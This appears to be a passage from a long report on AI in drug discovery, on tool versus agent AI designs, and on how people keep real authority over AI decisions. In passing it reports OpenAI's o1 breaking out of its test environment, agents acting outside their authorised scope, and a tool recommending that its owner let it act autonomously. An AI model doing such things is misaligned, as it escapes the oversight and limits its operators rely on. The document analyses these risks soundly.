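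When Teslo explained her work at a dinner, an employee of an AI company replied that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and implied that political obstacles would disappear. Teslo doubts that they would. She compares medicine to housing, where builders have had the technology for decades but prices keep rising for lack of political will. If an AI system did persuade regulators to change the rules, the regulators would still sign the new rules, but the system might have made the real decision.

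### The record of AI-designed drugs

Rentosertib is the furthest advanced of the drugs for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company that specialises in AI, developed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Existing medicines slow the disease but do not reverse it. One of the company's AI systems chose the protein TNIK as the target, and another generated compounds to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the team went from target to a candidate ready for final animal tests in about 18 months. In *AI Meets IPF*, the developers count 30 months from the start of the project to the first tests in people, compared with Narasimhan's average of four years.

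Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, describe the phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals and clinics to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. The main purpose was to test safety. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, though some patients on the drug had liver problems or diarrhoea.

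The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest daily dose, taken once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo. That difference of about 119 millilitres matters in a disease that can reduce capacity by around 200 millilitres a year. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the 95% confidence intervals ran from 11 to 186 for the drug and from −116 to 76 for the placebo. I roughly calculate from those intervals that the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 250 millilitres.

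Rentosertib needs a larger trial to show whether it works. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced one in which 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, doctors at 47 Chinese centres will measure how fast patients lose lung capacity. Insilico Medicine reports that the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3, if all goes well. Human trials began around the start of 2022, so approval would come about eight years later. AI saved time before the trials, but the rest of the process has moved at the industry's usual speed.

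*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% had passed phase 2. If drugs with those pass rates then did as well as others in phase 3 and review, about 18% would win approval, more than double today's figure. That would match the second case in the worked example. However, only ten drugs had finished phase 2, so one or two different results would have changed the phase 2 pass rate considerably. The strong phase 1 results show that AI can help design molecules that people tolerate, but they are much weaker evidence that AI can choose targets that matter.

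Other companies have had setbacks. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, had shelved several drugs and brought none to market, while its rival BenevolentAI left the Amsterdam stock exchange after a restructuring. Recursion called its decision to shelve the drugs "data-driven". Most drugs fail however people design them, so a few failures are weak evidence about AI.

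According to Rawat's *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2026 that the FDA had not yet cleared any AI-designed drug. It is hard to say exactly which drugs count as AI-designed, because drug companies have used machine learning for years without advertising it. For example, Moderna used some machine learning in developing its cancer vaccine, which entered human trials before ChatGPT came out.

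The executives in the Journal's story scorned bolder claims. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, recalled a technology leader telling him that AI would cure 90% of human disease within seven years. "That's complete BS," he said. Vertex had let about 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 compounds, and none of them produced a working drug. This is a fair test of what those companies could do with that data, but it is weaker evidence about newer systems or better data. Drug executives also have an interest in believing that outsiders cannot easily replace their expertise, although Narasimhan's seat on Anthropic's board gives him reason to lean the other way.

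Alex Devereson of the consultancy McKinsey told the Journal that about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages come from unintended effects in the body, which today's AI models struggle to predict. Javorsky says AI is doing a great job of predicting toxicity. Both could be right, because a model can recognise a compound that resembles known poisons and still miss a new kind of harm. Even if AI could remove every drug in that quarter before trials began, the success rate of drugs entering trials would rise only from about 8% to 10%. Most of the other failures happen because the drug does not help enough.

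### Could the trials be shorter?

Dario Amodei said in November 2026 that cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years*. Trials and review now take eight years on average. At that pace, the necessary drugs would all have to enter trials by about the end of 2028. His forecast therefore requires much shorter trials, very early discoveries or both.

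In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes ways to shorten drug testing and approval. He expects AI to produce drugs with larger benefits and fewer side effects, and thinks regulators now demand so many tests because most drugs disappoint. He wants agencies to set standards in advance for accepting AI predictions in place of some tests, such as toxicity studies in several animal species. Records of earlier patients could also replace part of the placebo group. If a drug works extremely well "out of the blue", he wants regulators to take the result seriously and have a faster way to approve the drug.

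The statistics support part of his case. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so if a drug works twice as well, a trial of 320 patients could shrink to 80. Teslo argued that a better chance of success does not bring proof any sooner, but a larger effect often does. The leukaemia drug imatinib went from its first human trial in 1998 to American approval in 2001. Researchers did not have to wait years to see its effect. In an early study, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took the higher doses.

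Imatinib had two advantages that most cancer drugs lack. A single genetic fault drives the leukaemia it treats, and doctors can follow the disease with a blood test. Researchers don't yet know how many other cancers have a weakness that one well-designed drug could exploit. If many do, a more intelligent researcher might find those drugs, and regulators would approve them quickly under existing rules. But if most tumours contain several kinds of cell that survive by different means, such drugs will be rare no matter how intelligent the researcher is.

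Small trials also miss rare harms. If none of 80 patients on a drug has a particular side effect, it could still affect nearly 4% of users. If none of 320 patients has it, that upper limit falls to about 1%. Many patients with a fatal cancer would accept that uncertainty, but it would be harder to justify for a pill that healthy people take for decades to prevent heart disease.

Researchers can learn sooner whether a slow-acting drug works by measuring a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood that changes before the patient's health does. A trial that measures a biomarker instead of survival might take months rather than years. Amodei and Teslo both want more of this, and Javorsky calls it "the highest-leverage technical problem in medicine".

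But researchers must first show that the biomarker can be trusted. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but in a later trial that counted deaths, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. To know that changing a biomarker helps people live longer, researchers need trials that record both the biomarker and how long people live. Those trials take as long as the ones the biomarker is meant to replace. AI could find promising biomarkers sooner, but it would need the same trials to learn from.

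For example, Insilico reports that its drug rentosertib lowered patients' "biological age" on six ageing clocks, which estimate a person's age from molecules in the body. Nobody has yet shown that lowering these estimates with a drug makes people live longer, so the result cannot replace a long trial.

Researchers can break out of this circle, but the first trials still take a long time. Once researchers had shown that lowering the amount of HIV in the blood kept patients alive, regulators accepted that reduction as evidence that later HIV drugs worked, and trials became much shorter. Old trials can help too, if researchers stored blood samples or scans and recorded who survived. An AI system could search this data for a biomarker that nobody had thought to look for. But a biomarker that works for one kind of drug may be misleading for another, so past trials help least with wholly new treatments,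 which are what Amodei hopes for.

According to Transformer, Amodei wants trials to be less demanding, while Teslo wants more early trials in people and wants them to start faster. Data from those trials would improve predictive validity, including that of AI models. Teslo's approach would cost more at first, but it doesn't depend on AI producing drugs as good as Amodei expects.

### Where more intelligence would help

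Greater intelligence would probably help most before phase 2, where seven in ten drugs now fail. A researcher who knew all of genetics and the results of every past trial could reject many bad targets that companies now pursue. The worked example shows how much someone waiting for a first treatment would gain from better odds. Greater intelligence could also lower costs. CAR-T therapy, which has sent some blood cancers into long remission, costs more than $400,000 because a laboratory has to prepare each patient's own cells. Javorsky thinks AI could help find a cheaper way to prepare them.

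Some of the years a drug spends in trials could be cut. Patients in rentosertib's phase 2a and phase 3 trials take the drug for 12 weeks and 52 weeks, about 15 months out of roughly eight years. Much of the remaining time goes on raising money, getting permission, recruiting patients, analysing results and waiting for review. AI systems could do some of this work and help find suitable patients, but regulators, hospitals and investors would have to change how they operate. Biology doesn't prevent those changes, and they don't require a superintelligence. But for an early cancer or a drug meant to slow ageing, follow-up takes most of the time, and only a trusted biomarker could shorten it.

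Even where prediction is the problem, a more general AI may not be the best solution. Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, said in an interview that most language models fail to master biology and that the future lies in building "more and more models of those narrow prediction problems" (Fortune, 2026). He compares people's grasp of biology to a toddler's grasp of language. But someone still has to decide which questions to use such models for, and a more capable general system might choose better than the companies whose drugs now fail in phase 2.

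## Could AI tools that are not autonomous deliver the same benefits?

AI can help find a drug without running the project. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a narrow tool to find the antibiotic halicin. They tested about 2,300 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli* and trained a neural network on the results. The network scored about 6,000 other compounds, and the researchers tested the 99 with the best scores. About half of these stopped the bacteria from growing, including halicin.

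An autonomous agent would do much more of the work. A hospital could ask it to find a drug against a resistant strain, and it would choose compounds, book time in a robotic laboratory, read the results and plan the next round of tests until it had a candidate. But this freedom carries risks. In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope on several occasions. Four proposals try to keep most of the benefits without giving agents open-ended autonomy.

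### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler points out that people value AI systems for the tasks they do, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. He proposes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a task with limited time and resources. One service would develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover everything a general agent could do.

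In a search for an antibiotic, one service might predict which compounds kill the bacterium, while others flag poisons and work out how to make the best candidates. Another might compare research plans and describe their likely effects on people. People would then choose a plan.

Nate Soares illustrated the danger of broad goals by imagining a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer and began stealing resources and kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give one system the whole job. Scientists, project managers, doctors and regulators already divide the work of medical research, and the law usually requires people to oversee the riskiest parts.

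He also expects competition to keep each service on its task, because a translation system that spent computing power on anything but translation would be less efficient. This is plausible for translation but less convincing for a service that plans research, because a good planner has to account for money, rivals and permission.

Drexler defines "comprehensive" to mean the same as "general" in AGI, and he includes a service that coordinates the others. So, by definition, people would lose no benefits. But the definition can't show that many bounded services would work together as well as one system with access to the whole project. Companies have since found it useful to build single models that translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry, although they also combine these models with specialised tools, as Drexler expected.

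### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that AI becomes uncontrollable when autonomy, generality and intelligence are all high in the same system. He worries least about systems that are high in only one, such as a program that bids in auctions, which is autonomous, or DeepMind's AlphaGo, which is extremely capable but only at the board game Go. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful but riskier. He would manage those carefully and would not build systems with all three.

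A laboratory looking for an antibiotic could therefore consult a capable general model and screen compounds with a narrow one, as long as its scientists decided which compounds to make and test. Aguirre would also let developers combine components into a highly capable general system, provided people could follow and control how the parts work together.

Where a system does act by itself, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. For example, a developer might prove mathematically that a person can always switch the system off. So far such proofs work only for short programs and simple properties, but Aguirre hopes AI will extend the method. The proofs of 2026 make that hope more realistic. However, nobody has a definition of safety for a laboratory robot that is as exact as the agreed statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

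The three properties are also matters of degree. Aguirre's rule needs a line somewhere between a tool that answers one question and an agent that runs a laboratory for a year, and OpenAI's agents already finish some research tasks that take people several hours.

### Prediction without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build AI that understands the world without acting on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts, neither of which has goals to pursue in the world. One part produces theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

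Such a system could still help choose experiments. Suppose a bacterium survives a drug either because it pumps the drug out or because an enzyme destroys the drug, and the two theories are equally likely. If both predict the same result for an experiment, running it would not help scientists decide between them. If another experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result under the pump theory and 10% under the enzyme theory, a positive result would raise the probability of the pump theory from 50% to 90%. Scientists could rank experiments this way using the system's predictions alone.

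In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training the predictor on data that presents most text as a record that somebody made a claim. For example, a company's statement that its product is safe would be evidence that the company said so, and the predictor would estimate separately whether the product is safe (*AI Safety*, 2026). This could be useful in medicine, where other scientists have been unable to reproduce many published findings.

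Training would also never reward a prediction for what happens after people act on it. Unlike an ordinary agent, which learns to bring about results that earn rewards, this predictor would only learn to explain a fixed set of data, so training would give it no reason to mislead a scientist. Before releasing an answer, the system would estimate how much harm the answer might cause and withhold it if the risk was too high.

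Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here, randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the data, before training has favoured any of them. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

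Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many related questions in a consistent way. An accountant hiding a theft similarly has to falsify many entries so that they all agree, which random mistakes would almost never do. But nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a real system. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. And Bengio and colleagues specify what data preparation must achieve but don't give a complete method for it.

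### Superintelligence for one field

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants systems that far surpass people, but mostly within particular fields. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes AI that works "within limits" on problems such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. He expects a set of specialised superintelligences to be easier to control than a single unlimited one. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Charts Ambitious AI Vision Beyond OpenAI*, Reuters reported that he saw a "line of sight" to medical superintelligence within two to three years.

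When developing an antibiotic, such a system might know more microbiology and chemistry than any scientist and plan much of the project itself. Its developers would limit what it could do without permission. For instance, they could let it order tests on bacteria by itself but require permission for tests on people.

Suleyman's main evidence is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnoses difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft reports that the system solved 85% of them, while doctors solved about 20%. The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they could not consult colleagues or reference books as they normally would. MAI-DxO achieved its best result by coordinating several roles played by o3, a general model from OpenAI. Its success therefore shows that developers can direct a general model at one field, but it is little evidence of whether they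 could build the same ability without one.

His proposal is also broader than its medical example suggests. The first application on his list is a personal AI companion that would help people learn, work and get things done, which covers more than one field.

### Why agents might beat tools

The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the most detailed objection to all these proposals in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that agents will be worth more to their users than tools and will also become more intelligent.

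His economic argument is that people want finished work. A driver using a map would rather already be at the destination than have good directions. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the work down. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed, by Amdahl's law. As machines improve, the supervisor causes a growing share of the delay and may add more mistakes than she catches.

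How much human approval slows research depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose bacteria need 18 hours to grow and a scientist then takes an hour to approve the next test. Removing the approval step would shorten each round by only about 5%. If the test were a computer simulation that took one minute, removing that step would make each round 61 times as fast. Human approval therefore slows software and mathematics research proportionally much more than laboratory work, and it slows clinical trials least because they take years.

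Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, while an agent can look for the data it lacks. A program that has seen 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat needs more pictures of cats, and would learn little from another thousand of dogs. A robot arm that moves at random may never grip anything, so a tool trained on records of those movements would have no successes to learn from. An agent can try its best idea, see what went wrong and improve.

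Choosing each test based on the results so far can save a lot of work. Suppose a scientist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 possible doses that stops a bacterium from growing. She could test every dose, or she could start in the middle and rule out half of the remaining doses after each result, which would take only ten tests. But if each test takes a night, those ten tests would take ten nights, while a robot could run all 1,000 side by side in one. If she were instead searching an unlimited supply of compounds, she couldn't test them all, so choosing well would matter much more.

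Gwern applies the same reasoning to neural networks themselves, which work better when they can choose which parts of a question to focus on, how long to spend on it and which examples to learn from. Other programs can choose the network's design. He also gives a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool if it has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because it can always decline to act and simply answer questions.

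Many of these choices do not require autonomy in Aguirre's sense. AlphaFold, for example, focuses on some parts of its input more than others but does not act in the world. Gwern's best example is AlphaGo, which reached professional level by copying human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself. But Aguirre counts AlphaGo as a safe tool because all its actions took place on a Go board. Gwern's argument is a stronger objection to Scientist AI, whose training rules out learning from the rewards of its own actions. People could still choose experiments from the predictor's rankings and add the results to the data for the next version, although this would take longer than letting an agent learn as it went.

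The proof that agents can't do worse than non-autonomous tools considers only performance. By that measure, an agent that finds an antibiotic a month sooner but sometimes breaks into another laboratory's computers would still count as better. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build, may need much more computing power to train, and could be delayed by laws or fear of disasters, but he expects the pressure to use them to remain.

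### From predictor to agent

Someone could also build a tool safely and then turn it into an agent. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, who said that both kinds of system calculate which action would best achieve a result, but a tool then displays the answer while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky meant this as reassurance, but it also means a programmer would have to change very little to turn a tool into an agent. A short program could ask a predictor which action is most likely to succeed, perform the action, report the result and ask again.

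Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent this. A more accurate predictor would also make a more effective agent. They suggest using the predictor as a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks those that look too dangerous. If an agent proposed installing new software in a laboratory, the predictor would first estimate what might go wrong. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that such a guardrail could in principle supervise any agent, however its developers built it. But it would protect people only if whoever ran the agent kept the guardrail switched on.

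A tool might recommend that its owner let it act autonomously. *Tools want to become agents* describes a case in which an owner asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources she already has. Her most powerful resource may be the tool, so the best plan could be to let it act. She could still refuse, but she would have to recognise what the plan involved.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can reliably make AIs that are only tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is good evidence about general models trained to complete tasks, but weaker evidence about a network that only scores compounds, and it doesn't test Bengio's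 claim that a different kind of training would avoid the problem.

Drexler accepts that no clear line separates safe services from dangerous agents, and that the services he proposes would make such agents easier to build. He thinks someone will probably build them unless others actively prevent it, but he hopes that advanced services for security and advice will already exist by then.

### Misuse of narrow tools

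Keeping a system narrow does not stop people from using it to do harm. Drug companies use AI to reject poisonous compounds, and a search for an antibiotic would do the same. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American company changed such a system to look for toxicity instead. The system had no autonomy and covered little besides molecules, but in less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the molecules, and anyone who wanted to would have needed chemicals, equipment and skill.

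A person who wants a chemical weapon must now find chemists willing to help, and a capable, obedient tool could replace some of them. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre therefore calls for strict limits on which systems developers may release for anyone to modify, since users can usually remove the safeguards. Those limits would also keep some useful tools away from honest scientists. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Bostrom warns that even a perfectly safe question-answering system could give its owner enormous power.

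### Liability and limits on computing power

Governments could weaken the commercial pressure Gwern describes by making companies pay for the harm their agents cause. Suppose an agent would earn a company $10 million more than a tool but had a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of damage. The expected damage would be $20 million, so a company that had to pay for it would choose the tool. But a company worth only $500 million could not lose more than that, so its expected loss would be $5 million and it would choose the agent. Liability would therefore work best if companies also had to buy insurance, and it could not deter companies from risking a disaster that left nobody to sue.

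Aguirre also supports caps on computing power to prevent superintelligence. Such caps would hardly hinder an antibiotic search, because many of the best scientific tools use far less computing power than the largest general models. But a cap only limits a system's capability, and wouldn't stop people from making a smaller model autonomous. A fixed cap would also become less effective as algorithms improved. If their efficiency doubled every year, after five years a system under the cap could do what would have required 32 times as much computing power at the start.

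Neither measure works well if only some countries or companies adopt it. Suleyman concedes that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely than his. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft is willing to give up some capability to keep people in control, but it cannot make that choice for its competitors.

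### Do specialised systems keep up?

Companies will have less reason to build autonomous general systems for science if narrower ones do the work equally well. So far, this varies by field. Narrow systems still predict protein shapes and weather well, but general models have overtaken specialised ones in mathematics. A ban on general models would therefore have deprived mathematicians of their best AI tools.

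A ban on autonomy might have hindered them less. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem far too fast for people to have supervised each step. But Alpöge directed Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis himself, which is closer to how Aguirre wants scientists to work. Claude must still have taken many steps between his instructions, so his proof shows only that people can get a major result while still directing the research.

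Biology would so far have lost very little by using only AI tools that are not autonomous, because people have still chosen the questions and run the experiments. The loss may grow as autonomous agents improve.

### What would be lost or delayed

The table shows how each design might affect the search for an antibiotic.

| Design | Who would choose the next experiment | What people would probably lose or wait longer for |
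|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI services | People, from plans that a service suggests | Speed, if the services coordinate badly |
| Aguirre's tools | Scientists, with advice from tools | Research that runs without supervision |
| Scientist AI | Scientists, from ranked predictions | Skills that need trial and error, such as handling laboratory equipment |
| Humanist superintelligence | A medical system, within set limits | Ideas from fields outside medicine |

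Jones's model of research gives a rough estimate of how much speed people would lose by keeping a tenth of their present tasks, such as choosing goals and approving experiments. If ordinary instruments still do half of today's machine tasks, the ceiling on the speed-up falls from 36 times to about 18. If extra money could not speed up any of the remaining work, the ceiling would fall from about 6 times to 4. In both cases, people would still have at least half of the maximum speed.

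The delay also depends on when each design is ready. Scientists already use narrow tools, so Aguirre's approach could begin now. A full Scientist AI would have to match the best general models before it could replace them, and the developers of those models spend far more money. Humanist superintelligence might arrive sooner because it can use existing general models, but it would then have some of their risks.

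Aguirre admits that cures for all diseases would take longer without superintelligence, and calls this "a real cost". He argues that people can wait until somebody knows how to build it safely, and that almost everyone would still benefit. But people who die of a disease in the meantime would not. His case is much stronger for a drug like halicin, which is held up by a lack of money for trials.

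## What would it mean for people to keep the decisions that matter?

Under Aguirre's proposal to build only tools, scientists would choose every experiment themselves. Governments and companies may want AI systems to do more than advise, and could still claim that people were in charge. Whether that claim was true would depend on how people and machines divided the work and whether the people knew enough to disagree with the machines.

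### Five arrangements

Suppose a new virus is spreading, and a health ministry has an aligned AI system that receives data from every hospital and laboratory in the country. The table shows five ways the ministry could use it, ordered from most to least human involvement.

| Arrangement | How the schools in one district would close | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| People decide on advice | The system forecasts the effects of several measures, and the minister chooses one of them or something else | Schools stay open |
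| People approve each action | The system drafts an order to close the schools, and an official signs or rejects it | Schools stay open |
| People can veto | The system issues the order, which takes effect after 24 hours unless an official objects | Schools close |
| People set goals and review results | Parliament tells the system to keep hospitals less than 90% full with as few lost school days as possible, and checks the results every month | The system goes on opening and closing schools to meet those goals |
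| People can only revoke the mandate | The system also decides how to weigh hospital beds against school days, and parliament can dismiss it but cannot change its orders | The system goes on as it sees fit |

The move from approval to veto matters more than it may seem, because it changes what happens when an official is asleep or busy. An order that needs her signature is blocked, but one she can only veto goes through.

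European lawmakers already use vetoes and revocable mandates with each other. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, lets the European Commission change certain details of the law. A change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, where national governments sit, objects within three months. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, but changes already in force remain valid. A parliament that dismissed the epidemic system would face a similar limit, because it could not recover the vaccines already used. It would also need officials who still knew how to manage an epidemic without the system.

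A ministry could move between arrangements. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes to adjust an AI system's authority continuously as evidence about it comes in. Officials might approve every order at first, then switch to a veto after a year of good results. But a year of ordinary flu would provide little evidence of how the system would handle a new virus, when its decisions would matter most.

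### Formal and real authority

The table describes who has the right to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls this right formal authority and distinguishes it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often have little control over what it does.

In their model, a boss and an adviser choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. The boss learns which project is best for her with probability *p*, which she can raise by spending more time on the question. The adviser learns the facts with probability *q*. If the boss knows the answer, she picks the best project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the adviser knows, she accepts his suggestion, because choosing blindly could be much worse. His favourite project is worth α*B*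 to her on average, where α (alpha) measures how closely their interests match and equals 1 when they match perfectly. Her expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of her time, is

*pB* + (1 − *p*)*q*α*B*.

Knowing for certain would therefore be worth *B*(1 − α*q*) more to her than knowing nothing. The better informed the adviser is, and the closer his interests are to hers, the less she gains by finding out for herself.

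Suppose *B* is 100 for a health minister, and we subtract 50*p*² for the time she spends investigating. Her best choice of *p* is then 1 − α*q*. With a human adviser who knows the answer half the time and has an α of 0.6, she investigates enough to know the answer herself in 70% of cases. With an AI adviser for which both *q* and α are 0.99, that share falls to 2%, and she accepts the system's suggestion in 97% of cases. Her formal authority is unchanged, but nearly all the real authority has moved to the system.

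Her expected benefit after costs rises from about 55 to 98, so by her own standards she is right to stop investigating. She has not been lazy or been tricked. In this model, the AI system takes over real authority because it is aligned and well informed.

Aghion and Tirole also consider why a boss might give away the right to decide. An adviser works harder on proposals that nobody can overrule, and people are more willing to take a job that gives them a say. Neither reason clearly applies to an AI system, which could work equally hard whether or not anyone might overrule it. People could therefore keep formal authority over such systems and lose little by doing so. They would also gain little, because the right to decide changes the result only when both sides know the facts and disagree. For given values of *p* and *q*, that right is worth *pqB*(1 − α), which for the minister and her AI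 adviser is about 0.02 out of 100.

The model assumes that the boss knows α. Suppose the minister believes it is 0.99 when it is really 0.6. She will still investigate only enough to know the answer in 2% of cases, and her expected benefit will be about 60 instead of the 68 she could get by investigating more. Checking some decisions would also help her discover that the system's aims differed from hers. The model doesn't include that benefit, but it is a reason to keep checking even a system that everyone believes is aligned.

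Aghion and Tirole find several conditions that move real authority to the adviser, and most of them arise in an epidemic. A boss with too many subordinates has little time to study each proposal, and she investigates less when a decision is urgent. If several people share the benefits of a good decision, each may rely on the others to study the proposal. A boss who can step in only after a decision has taken effect will let smaller mistakes stand, because reversing them would cost more than it saves. If reopening a district's schools early would cost £5 million, officials who want to save money will keep a closure that wastes £4 million.

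A minister who decides after taking an AI system's advice may still have little real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI, and points out that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers still sign off. If the epidemic system offers three plans that all close schools, the minister is unlikely to choose one that keeps them open. She could ask a second system to argue for the best plan the first left out. This works better if the second system is not a copy of the first, since a copy would tend to overlook the same plans.

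It is hard to measure who has real authority. One could count how often people overrule the system, but Aghion and Tirole warn that an adviser may hold back a proposal he expects the boss to reject. A low count could therefore mean that people have great influence or that they have none.

Voters could hand over real authority too. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Artificial delegates learned how participants voted and stood in for those who were absent. The results matched those under full turnout, and minorities got what they wanted more often than when absent voters had no delegate. This suggests delegates could represent people's existing preferences well. But a resident who attends a meeting may hear an argument and change her mind, which a delegate trained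 on her past votes would not predict.

### When does review help?

Requiring a person to review an AI system's decisions sounds like a safe choice, but review can make the results worse. Suppose the system errs in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer catches a share *s* of the errors, and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, review helps only when

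*e* × *s* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The figures below are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions.

| In 1,000 decisions | System errs in 10% of cases | System errs in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 50 | 5 |
| Correct decisions she overturns | 18 | About 20 |
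| Errors after review | 68 | About 25 |

The same reviewer, working equally well on both systems, cuts the weaker system's error rate by nearly a third but makes the better system's about two and a half times as high. With these values of *s* and *f*, review stops helping once the system's error rate falls below about 3.8%.

Missing a system's error and overriding a correct decision rarely do equal harm. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer overturns about four correct decisions for every error she catches, so review is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong override. Closing a school for a week by mistake may well be less than a quarter as bad as missing the start of an outbreak. But if the system's error rate fell to 0.1%, a missed error would have to do about 40 times as much harm as a wrong override for review to be worthwhile.

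Better procedures could lower *f*. A reviewer who doubts an order could ask for more evidence or a second opinion before overturning it, which would take some time but prevent many wrong overrides. Measuring the real values of *s* and *f* requires experiments with reviewers. The test also considers only results, so it leaves out any value people place on deciding for themselves.

### The limit of attention

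Review also takes time. A person who spends ten minutes on each decision can review 48 in an eight-hour day. If 1,000 agents each made one decision an hour around the clock, they would make 24,000 a day, which would take 500 people to review. A single official who tried to approve them all in an eight-hour day would have 1.2 seconds for each. OpenAI ran as many as 10,000 agents on the Navier-Stokes problem. If they made decisions at the same rate, 10,000 agents would need 5,000 reviewers.

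*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) compares this to span of control, the number of people one manager can direct. It calls for research on how many AI agents an expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many errors. It also borrows the aviation term "authority gradient" for a gap in skill or rank so wide that junior staff don't voice their concerns. A reviewer might similarly hesitate to contradict a system with a much better record than her own.

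Aghion and Tirole show that a boss in a human organisation may benefit from taking on more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because they work harder when they know she won't interfere. If AI agents work equally hard under close supervision, overloading their reviewer has no such benefit.

People could examine a random sample instead. A reviewer who checks 48 of 24,000 decisions has a 99% chance of drawing at least one error if the system errs in 10% of cases, though she might not recognise it. If only one of the 24,000 is disastrous, her chance of drawing it is 0.2%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way for people who set goals and review results to judge a system's general quality, but it is unlikely to stop a rare disaster.

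A second AI system could choose the cases for people to examine. If it checked every decision and disagreed with 1% of them, people would have 240 cases a day, enough work for five reviewers. But people would never see the mistakes that both systems made, and the system that selected the cases would gain some authority over the reviewers.

### Meaningful human control

Similar worries arose earlier over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should have "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but nobody had defined it in enough detail for engineers to build it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to provide that definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that involving a person is not enough, because that person may only press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking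 and tracing.

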